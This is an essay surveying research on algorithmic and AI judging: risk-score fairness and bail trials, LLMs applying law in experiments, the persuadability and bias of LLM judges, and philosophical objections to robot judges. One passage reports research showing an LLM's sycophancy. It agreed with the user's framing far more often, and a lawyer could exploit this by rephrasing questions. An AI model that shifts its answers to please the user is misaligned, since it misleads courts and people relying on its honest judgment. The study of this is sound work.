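FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV (positive predictive value), also called precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR (true positive rate), also called recall, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms.

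The formula accounts for much of the gap ProPublica found in Broward County, where the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If white defendants had had the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants and differed only in how often they reoffended, their false positive rate would have been about 27%.

A court could still equalise the false positive rates. If it lowered group A's rate to 10% and kept 60% of flags correct, the tool could flag only 125 people in that group, 75 of them correctly. The tool would then miss 85% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. Alternatively, the court could accept flags that are more reliable in one group than in the other.

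None of this shows that COMPAS is fair. The values of p come from arrests and charges. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the real difference in reoffending is smaller than the measured one, and a score can look equally accurate for both groups when it isn't. Chouldechova also points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the harm depends on how officials use the score. A false alarm may do no harm if it leads to an offer of help with finding work, but it is a serious injustice if it leads to a longer sentence.

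### What judges do with the scores

People who favour risk scores usually compare them with unaided judges, who also make mistakes and work from limited information. The best-known evidence is a 2018 study of New York City bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues. Jailed defendants have no chance to reoffend, so the study relied on differences in how many people each judge releases. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the defendants released by lenient judges give some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The study's simulations suggested that if a city released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, it could jail fewer people without more crime, or reduce crime without jailing more people.

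But in the simulations, the algorithm's ranking determines who goes free, whereas judges in real courts can ignore it and often do. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk tool in about 10% of cases. In two randomized trials of the PSA, judges disagreed with it far more often.

The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains, a court employee numbered the cases as they came in, and the trial's only judge saw the PSA for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did. In both groups, most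 disagreements were cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant without it.

The team then asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the PSA, where a mistake meant either releasing someone who then got into trouble or demanding cash from someone who would not have. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But the two sets of defendants differed only by chance, so about the same share of each would behave well if released. If the judge released more of these people in one set, he or she must have demanded cash from fewer of them. On this measure the PSA made no significant difference. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, at least for missed court dates and violent crime, because more people who posed no problem would have faced a demand for cash. A large language model that the team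 tried in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

The second trial, in four Utah counties, had the opposite result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided bail from the papers alone, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. These judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When they didn't see the PSA, they set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases despite what would have been a recommendation to release. Seeing the PSA reduced this to 46.1%. Among only the cases where the recommendation was release, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen it and 72% of the time if they had.

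A judge in Wisconsin was more lenient than the tool's recommendations, while judges in Utah using the same tool were harsher. The local tables that turn scores into recommendations and the lack of a hearing in Utah may each explain part of this difference. Whatever the reason, the effect of a risk score in one court is a poor guide to its effect in another.

In Utah, the PSA led judges to require cash bail from fewer people whom it rated as safe to release, but it is unclear whether this was an improvement. Among cases where the PSA recommended release but judges did not see it, 14.0% of defendants given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. These raw figures could mean that the judges had spotted something the PSA missed, or that cash bail made rearrest more likely, for instance by causing people to lose their jobs.

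Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores are generally flawed because they estimate what a person will do if released, while a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. For others, bail would prevent a crime, and for a fourth group it would provoke one. Two defendants can have the same risk score even if bail would stop one from reoffending and have no effect on the other, and only the first gives the judge a reason to set bail. The team proposes "triage scores" that would take these differences into account, but has not built one for courts to use.

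They also calculated whether the PSA improved judges' decisions under different assumptions about how bad cash bail is compared with a new crime. The worse cash bail is assumed to be, the better the decisions made with the PSA look, because they were more lenient. Whether the PSA helped in Utah therefore depends partly on a value judgement that no experiment can settle.

### Do the trials measure the right thing?

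Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object to the design of trials like the one in Dane County. That trial's analysis assumed that showing the judge a score in one case has no effect on the decision in another. But the same judge decided all the cases, and people like to be consistent. A judge who sees scores in only half of cases may also give them less attention than one who sees them in every case.

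Suppose a judge would be more lenient than the recommendation in 20 of every 100 cases and would agree with it in the rest. In a trial that shows scores for half the cases, the judge might follow the recommendation in half of these disagreements, so the score would change 10 decisions per 100 cases in which the judge sees it. If the court then adopted the score for every case, the judge might get used to it and follow the recommendation in 70% of disagreements. The score would then change 14 decisions per 100 cases, so the trial would have underestimated its effect.

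A trial can also overestimate the tool's effect. If the tool rates many people as high risk, a judge may start to disregard the warnings, and this would happen more in a court that used the tool for everyone. In a third model, judges lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes, so the trial's result depends on how accurate the tool is during the trial. Earlier research, including Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, treated a judge's willingness to follow a score as a fixed trait.

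When Raji and Liu simulated several judges using the Dane County data, changing how often each judge saw the scores altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. The simulations assume that judges behave as the models describe, so they show only how large the error could be. The Dane County researchers had looked for effects of one case on another and found none. Raji and Liu reply that this test could detect only effects that depend on the order of the cases. It could not detect the effect of seeing scores half the time, because that rate stayed the same throughout the trial.

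The same objection applies to Utah, where judges also saw the PSA for some defendants and not for others. Raji and Liu suggest giving some judges the score in every case and others in none. That would require many judges, because judges can differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to the score.

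## Can software reach the legally correct decision?

A model that predicts rulings well also reproduces the judges' mistakes, so a supporter of robot judges needs software that gets the law right. The accuracy argument for such software is simple:

1. Good judging means reaching legally correct and consistent decisions.
2. Software reaches such decisions more often than human judges do.
3. So software should decide cases.

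A judge can be consistent without being correct, for example by miscounting the 30-day payment deadline in the same way every time. But inconsistency is unfair in its own right, for example if two builders lay equally uneven tiles and only one gets paid because different judges heard their cases.

Some economists and lawyers see accuracy as the central purpose of courts. Hasday (2025) cites the American judge Richard Posner, who held that a legal procedure, viewed economically, should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the system. On that view, a machine as accurate as a judge would be an improvement if it were cheaper. Critics who value mercy, or who want a person to answer for the ruling, reject this view of judging, and they can do so even if software turns out to be more accurate.

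Testing whether software is more accurate than people requires giving both the same case. Two research teams persuaded dozens of US federal judges to take part in such experiments, although *The Judge Variable* (2025) calls this approach impractical because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later gave the same cases to LLMs.

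### A war crimes appeal

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They created four versions of the case by varying whether the lower court's decision followed an earlier ruling or went against it, and whether the papers made the defendant look sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal issue. Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more, but the defendant's character influenced the judges much more than the precedent did.

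In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had in the same experiment. Lawyers call this *formalism*, which means deciding by the legal rules alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write and then lightly edited.

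The sample of judges was small, with about eight for each version of the case. The precedent was also weak, so it is not clear that GPT-4o was legally right to follow it or that a judge who declined to was wrong. OpenAI has since released several much stronger models than GPT-4o.

Other experiments do support the finding that sympathy affects judges. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie asked whether judges follow the law or their feelings. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges were more likely to strike down a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates if the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than if he was a man arrested for a violent crime. They knew the ruling would apply to every inmate either way.

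### A car accident

The second experiment had a clearer right answer. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The judges had to decide which of two states' laws governed the compensation, which one of the states capped. Half the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where a rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Here that pointed to the state where both parties lived.

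| Court | Accident in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

In a follow-up study, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which applied the correct law 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that some judges had made plain factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

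There were two possible answers, so judges tossing coins would have scored 50%. But the judges probably weren't guessing. An earlier version of the paper, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2021), reported that many of them awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. A judge who always awarded full compensation would be right in half of the versions of the case. So would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, and *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) says that judges in the South Dakota court tended to do this although they were supposed to use the newer standard. A score of 52% is therefore compatible with judges who had settled habits and followed them even when the law required a different result.

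This time the judges showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic party. The evidence that sympathy sways judges is therefore mixed, but the evidence that they often misapply technical rules under time pressure looks stronger. The judges in the study had 50 minutes, whereas a judge deciding a real case would usually have more time and law clerks to help.

GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that software can apply settled law, including standards that point clearly one way, to agreed facts. Later models are stronger, so there is little reason to expect them to fail at this. The experiment did not require GPT-5 to decide which witness to believe or resolve a hard case.

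### Errors or discretion?

Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error because the original study had done so. They also conceded that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. This could explain departures in South Dakota, but not in Wyoming, where the rule allowed no discretion. If discretion explained most of the departures, there should have been far fewer in Wyoming, but judges there followed the law only somewhat more often, and the difference was not statistically significant. A South Dakota judge who falls back on the old rule also does not seem to be adapting the law to the circumstances.

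In their first paper, Posner and Saran had argued more broadly that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They saw a clue that GPT-4o was the worse judge in the fact that it had decided like the students, since hardly anyone thinks students judge better than professionals. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quoted this reasoning with some amusement. Posner repeated it in the lecture, asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

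The clue is weak because students would make poor judges for many reasons that the experiment didn't test, such as having no practice at running a trial or assessing a witness. Students may follow precedent better than judges do. The sympathetic details were irrelevant to the legal question, so they gave the judges no good reason to decide differently.

A departure is easier to defend if the judge is willing to write the reason into the judgment, where the losing side can challenge it. A judge might explain that applying a deadline to a claimant in a coma would defeat the deadline's purpose, but no judge would write that an appeal succeeded because the defendant seemed likeable. Lawyers disagree about how far the law permits departures based on a rule's purpose. Posner and Saran conclude that whether GPT-4o was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal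 philosophy.

Newer models can still be too rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026) compares each model's decision with three reference decisions: the correct one, one that applies the rules too rigidly, and one that uses discretion without a legal basis. GPT-5.6 came closest to the correct decision in 94% of cases, to the rigid one in 5% and to the ungrounded one in 1%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 84%, 12% and 4%. These two models made few mistakes, but most were too rigid. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, erred more often by using discretion without a legal basis, with figures of 34%, 20% and 45%. The scores depend on whether the benchmark's designers correctly judged where justified discretion ends.

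### How much should the advocates matter?

In a hard case, a judge has to listen to both sides. *Persuadability* is how much the decision in the same case changes with the quality of the advocates' arguments. The hearing is a formality if a judge has none, but if a judge has too much, the side with the better lawyer wins whatever the merits.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how persuadable LLMs are when acting as judges. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs of differing skill, acting as advocates, wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. In each trial, an LLM judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and named the winner. The researchers ran about 24,000 trials across 20 set-ups, some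 of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

Each advocate argued for either side at random, so if the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half the time. For two advocates who met n times and won m₁ and m₂ of those contests, persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, p is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points above an even split. A value of 0.5 means the same advocate always wins.

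On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of contests, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90%.

Suttle and Lillis point out that a model with a low score may have formed its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one and be choosing more or less at random. They therefore ran two more tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the model to decide without any arguments, then gave it an argument only for the side it had ruled against.

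| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins | Winner changes when order is swapped | Answer changes after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

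The columns after the first suggest that GPT-5 nano was mostly guessing, although in the first column it looks as independent as the large models. The large models' answers were much more consistent, but a legally irrelevant change of order still changed the winner in at least one trial in nine. All of these models are about a year old or more, and later ones may be more consistent.

A judge should be somewhat persuadable, because a better advocate may raise a legal point that the judge would have missed. To see whether legal content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same model argue against each other and gave only one a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore had some effect, though this doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' advantage came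 from style.

Without a comparable figure for human judges, which nobody seems to have produced, it is hard to say whether 58% or 71% is too high. Lawyers' win rates in real courts are a poor substitute, since good lawyers can choose strong cases. A proper test would assign advocates to sides at random, as Suttle and Lillis did. Distinguishing a true win rate of 58% from 50% would take roughly 300 decisions, so a group of 61 judges would have to decide about five cases each, which is a lot to ask but not impossible. Until somebody runs such a test, the results can show that one model is more persuadable than another, but not that LLMs are more persuadable than judges.

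### Asking an LLM what a word means

A judge can also use an LLM for a single question within a case. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a US federal appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted an LLM and described the experience in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The court decided the case on another ground.

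Many American judges read legal texts by their *ordinary meaning*, which is roughly what the words would convey to a typical reader. They often consult dictionaries, but someone has to choose among the definitions. Newsom reasoned that a model trained on a vast amount of everyday language might provide useful evidence of how people use a word, and judged the idea a "pretty firm 'maybe'". *Ai judges arbitration* reports that Newsom proposed treating the output as one of several data points and acknowledged that models invent things and miss speech that never reached the internet, and that future litigants might manipulate them.

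*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the practice "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive front with nothing behind it, because an LLM can produce fluent text without doing the principled work that makes a judge's reading legitimate. The objection is stronger against letting an LLM interpret a whole contract than against Newsom's modest proposal, since judges find dictionaries useful even though they don't reason about the dispute either.

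However, an LLM's answer can depend on how the user phrases the question, whereas a dictionary gives every reader the same definition. In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when the opposing argument came in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier answer and presented the argument as the user's reply. The facts and the argument were the same in both cases. The researchers attribute the difference to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user that models learn in training. A lawyer could exploit this by trying twenty phrasings and showing the court the most favourable answer. A judge who wants to use an LLM as evidence could ask the question in several ways and publish every prompt and answer. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the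 design of the interface also affects how judges use a model's output.

Words like "reasonable" are harder to interpret than "landscaping", because the court wants to know what people ought to do as well as how they talk. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 LLMs 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how long a building project may overrun and how much notice a landlord should give before entering. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared the answers with those from a survey of 500 people. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal.

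The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly on construction delays. But on most questions, the models agreed with each other far more than people did. Most models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. On the question of how much unexpected cost is reasonable in a $10,000 building contract, at least half of the models' answers were the same number, while people's answers varied by hundreds of dollars. On some questions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, the models varied more than people did.

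Predictable answers help the builder and the homeowner settle. But if people disagree about what is reasonable, a single figure hides the disagreement. Twelve copies of a model are also a poor replacement for twelve jurors, because they are likely to make the same mistake, and an appeal to a similar model might well repeat it.

The models' typical answers also differed from people's in ways that tended to favour governments and companies.

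| Reasonable amount | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Some of this may reflect legal knowledge rather than political leaning. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which is exactly the models' median. A model that repeats the statutory figure may be accurate about the law but a poor guide to public opinion. The researchers also told the models to answer without reasoning, an instruction a court would have no reason to give. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people.

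### Bias and variation between runs

Software doesn't get hungry or tired, but it can learn human prejudices from its training data. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for two biases, usually running each prompt ten times. The study was small, and its author was at a New Jersey high school.

One is the tendency to think better of people because something bad has happened to them. The models rated the character of a student who had lent her iPad to a classmate. In one version, the classmate broke it. People in earlier research rated the victim 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale, and the models rated her between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher.

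The other is the effect of prestige. In an employment discrimination case, the models awarded between 1.6 and 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in studies of people. The prestige of an expert witness's university also affected the models less than it had affected people. Liu took the human figures from studies that used different cases and methods, so these comparisons are rough.

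The variation between runs is more worrying. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. An average over ten runs might look fair, but a litigant in a real court would get the result of only one run. A court could run the model many times and take the middle answer, which would reduce the variation but leave any bias in place.

### Measuring accuracy in hard cases

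The researchers could give GPT-5 a score of 100% because the accident case had an answer they could look up. In a hard case, it isn't obvious what to check a model's output against.

Researchers could treat the court's actual decision as the correct one. In Suttle and Lillis's 15 appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning had a clear preference in 13 and favoured the winning side in only 6 of them. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning had a clear preference in 11 and favoured the winning side in 5. Both models did about as well as chance. But at least one appeal judge had dissented in every case, and on a three-judge panel a single changed vote would have reversed the "correct" answer.

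Experts could instead grade the reasoning without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, but they disagree about that too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam to which three human examiners gave scores of 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner gave minimal credit because the candidate had left out the decisive section of the statute, while another considered it implicit in the answer. Three LLMs agreed more closely, scoring the answer between 5.5 and 6, but their scores were near the human average and did not settle whether the omission justified minimal credit. The study of GPT-5.4 on European free-expression cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, likewise found that LLM graders were reliable but only weakly aligned with human ones. Replacing the experts with software might therefore make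 the grades more uniform without making them more trustworthy.

Researchers can more easily test for mistakes that they can recognize without knowing the right answer. A decision should not change when the parties swap places, when the defendant becomes more likeable in ways the law ignores, or when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Researchers can run these checks on any case, however hard, and could run some of them on human judges. A model that fails them is unreliable, but passing them doesn't establish that a decision is right, since a model that always ruled for landlords would also pass.

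It also matters who runs the tests, because a company selling a judicial tool has an interest in the result. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for independent benchmarking, in which a public body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology might take part if there were enough funding.

An independent tester would still need to decide what to reward. Frazier and Cox (2026), discussing a forthcoming article by the law professor Courtney Cox, consider the common reply that people have a right to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Cox objects that this assumes we know what "better" means, when judges are often unsure what they ought to do. GPT-5 will rank above the 61 federal judges if the tester counts every departure from a rule as an error, but it may not if the tester thinks some of those judges were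 right to compensate the injured person in full.

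## Arguments that a judge must be human

Suppose a machine's rulings are as correct as the best judge's. It finds facts as well as any court can, applies rules and standards properly, and writes opinions that lawyers cannot tell from a good judge's. An objection to robot judges based only on their mistakes would not apply to this machine.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judges that will hold as the technology improves. They expect the usual one, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken.

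The arguments matter more in some cases than in others, so it helps to keep three examples in mind. A driver contests a €60 parking fine because a tree hid the sign. Two separated parents each want their nine-year-old daughter to live with them. A court must choose between life imprisonment and a shorter term for a convicted murderer.

### Volokh's persuasion test

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks no good objection to a robot judge would remain if a program passed the test he proposes in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). The test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten human judges write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, compares the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It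 need not match the best one, because courts cannot fill every post with the best judge. For a seat on a supreme court, the human contestants would be experienced appeal judges.

The panel assesses how persuasive each opinion is. Volokh avoids asking which opinion is correct, because lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling correct and some doubt that a standard like reasonableness has a single right answer. Evaluators still know whether an opinion convinced them that the result was right.

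The same idea suggests a design for the machine. Let R be the set of possible results, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the software can write for result r, and P(M(r)) how persuasive that opinion is to the evaluators. The machine chooses

the r in R with the highest P(M(r))

In the dispute over the tiled bathroom, the AI judge would write the best judgment it could for the builder, another for the homeowner and a third awarding a reduced sum, then issue whichever scored highest. Deciding whom to believe needs a different test, because a persuasive account of the facts may be false. In that test, the contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know who lied.

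Passing the test would justify what Volokh calls a promotion. Law firm partners check a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust the junior's judgment, and then stop. A court could do the same with software once its judges found that they almost never had to change the drafts.

However, persuasion is an imperfect sign of correctness. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the stronger advocates won more often even though sides were assigned at random. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, and that someone convinced by an opinion can hardly still call it wrong. But his machine searches for whatever convinces the panel much harder than a human judge does when drafting an opinion, so it would tend to produce opinions with flaws that the panel overlooks. Volokh concedes a similar problem with predictions of how a new legal rule will work in practice, where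 the machine might pass only because the evaluators themselves have poor foresight.

The perfectly accurate machine does not need Volokh's test to prove its accuracy, but the principle behind the test is still relevant because most of the arguments for human judges reject it. The principle is that we should evaluate judges by their rulings, not by how they reach them.

### Judges who make law

In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) argue that judges in common law countries help make the law. Courts in these countries, which include England and the United States, follow earlier decisions, so a judge who settles a new question also makes a rule for later cases. Making a good rule takes moral and political judgment about what a society now needs. In *Roe v. Wade*, their example, the US Supreme Court had to deal with the morality of abortion, the powers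 of the states and how to read an old constitution in a changed country. Models learn from past legal material, so they argue that a machine judge would rely on past law and the law would stop developing. D'Amato had conceded this about his own proposal in 1977.

Valvoda and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better models may ease. It already seems less serious than it did in 2023, because current LLMs are trained on far more than old judgments and can readily write an argument for abandoning a precedent. Volokh also suggests that a court could replace its machine every three years, with a panel of evaluators serving long, staggered terms to choose the new one. The choice would then follow lasting changes in attitudes rather than passing moods. A human council could review the most divisive rulings. Volokh expects few of these, since about half of the US Supreme Court's opinions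 are unanimous and more than two-thirds have at most two dissenters.

Under this scheme people would still shape the law, but they would do so when choosing the machine, before hearing from the parties whose case will change the law. Legislators also work in advance and in general terms, but common-law judges have the advantage of seeing what a proposed rule would do to two actual people.

If the law does not yet contain an answer, it is unclear what it would mean for the machine in the thought experiment to be as correct as the best judge. Somebody has to choose an answer, and being good at choosing does not give anyone the authority to do it. Voters can remove legislators, and in many countries elected politicians have a say in who becomes a senior judge. This version of the argument would apply to any machine, however capable, until the public gave it that authority.

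This argument has much less force against automating routine first-instance cases, because a ruling on a parking fine, for example, normally binds nobody else. Valvoda and colleagues say that the legal system expects lower judges to apply the law that higher courts have set. They also describe a proposal to replace lower judges with software and keep human judges for appeals.

Appeal judges can develop the law only in the cases that reach them, and few people will appeal over €60. A single program that decides every case also makes something like law without setting any precedent. England had 3,174 judicial posts in 2020, and when judges interpret "reasonable care" differently, a higher court can see that the question is open. A program would apply one interpretation everywhere from the first day. Valvoda and colleagues think automation inherently concentrates power in this way and risks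 spreading a bad ruling through the system before anyone has had time to challenge it.

Volokh suggests having several separately written programs vote, at least on questions of fact. Voting would help only if the programs sometimes disagreed for good reasons, but the LLMs in Patel and colleagues' study mostly gave the same judgments about what is reasonable.

### Deciding for reasons

A more familiar objection is that a computer does not understand what it is doing. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for matching symbols and passes out replies that look fluent. The legal scholars Kerr and Mathen, whom Volokh quotes at length, draw a related point from Wittgenstein. People learn to follow rules by growing up among others who follow them and coming to feel bound by the rules, whereas a machine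 has no such upbringing and does not feel bound.

Volokh answers by imagining two machine judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules that its programmers wrote into it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If expert readers found that Robby's opinions fitted the rules better than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby and not worry about which was "really" following rules.

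In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues against AI judges without relying on any claim about understanding or consciousness. The paper's syntax monster is an imaginary being in a universe where statistical patterns in existing texts determine every future text, so it can predict, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written.

The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to follow certain others. That explains the ruling, but it is not even a bad reason for Tom to pay. The printed judgment does contain legal reasons, since a human judge's would have, but they are not why the monster ruled as it did. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the same is true of AI:

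1. Human decisions can easily rest in part on normative reasons, meaning reasons that bear on what someone ought to do, and they often do.
2. A decision that rests on no normative reason at all is undesirable.
3. AI decisions rest only on correlations and so on no normative reason at all.
4. So AI decisions are undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be.

The standard in the second premise is deliberately low. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because "the rule requires it" is at least an attempt to justify the result. The argument also does not cover every kind of work. The monster could write an economist's market forecast perfectly well, because such a forecast rests on correlations. If the argument succeeds, it also supplies the explanation that Weizenbaum's objection lacked.

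Volokh had anticipated some of this. He wants the machine to give reasons that support its ruling, but they need not be the reasons that produced it. He thinks human judges often work the same way, finding that they believe one witness over another and then looking for an explanation that will persuade people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges never decided for reasons, this would discredit human courts without making machine courts any better. He adds that many disputes have no right outcome until a court settles them, so the outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it. Weighing reasons gives a process a claim to be defensible that merely finding correlations does not.

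The third premise is the doubtful one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that it is true of all AI, past, present and future. But an expert system applies a rule when it finds an invoice overdue because the contract allows 30 days, and applying a rule mechanically is enough to meet his standard.

The premise is open to question for LLMs too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the firing of a judge's neurons does not show that the judge lacks reasons, because reasoning takes place at a higher level. A defender of LLMs can reply that their statistics are also the lower level, and that what matters is whether the whole system responds to legal reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects this reply because he thinks an algorithm's workings reduce to the electronics beneath them in a way that human reasoning does not reduce to the brain, but philosophers dispute that contrast.

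Experiments can indicate what a model responds to. GPT-5 decided the car-accident case differently depending on which state's court was hearing it, as it should have, so the law affected its decision. But in Suttle and Lillis's tests, changing the order of the parties sometimes changed the winner, so something other than the stated reasons must have influenced those results. Whether a machine decides for reasons therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and the degree may change with the technology. The argument is most convincing against a court that would issue a forecast of judges' decisions as its ruling.

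### Reciprocity

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions about others should be open to such decisions themselves. A judge who sends somebody to prison could one day stand trial, and this gives the act of judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god". Nobody can imprison a machine or take away its children. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, however accurate the machines are.

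Volokh, who takes the other side, quotes a 1968 song by Yuliy Kim that expresses a similar idea. Kim wrote it in honour of two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The singer sees the judges, with their grey hair and families, as the same kind of people as the lawyer, and thinks they should be ashamed not to understand others like them. The song also shows that a judge's being human guarantees little, since those judges were human and still failed to understand.

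The criminal jury, the main example in Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, suits the argument well because jurors are ordinary citizens, any of whom might later be a defendant. The argument fits professional judges less well. An immigration judge who is a citizen does not face deportation, a judge without children cannot lose custody of a child, and no judge can become a company, though companies are often litigants. If we accept all these judges, reciprocity can only require something looser, perhaps that a judge live under the law in general. A machine does not meet that requirement either, but it is hard to see why that should matter in a dispute between two companies over a delivery date.

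Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replied in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that reversible roles serve further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be to stop rulers from imposing burdens that they will never bear. The people who commission and run a machine have comforts to protect, even though the machine has none. Valvoda and colleagues worry about these people because a system's administrators are much less exposed to its decisions than a trial judge is. They also point out that lawmakers who suffer under a bad rule learn that it is bad. A government could collect some of that information from complaints and appeals.

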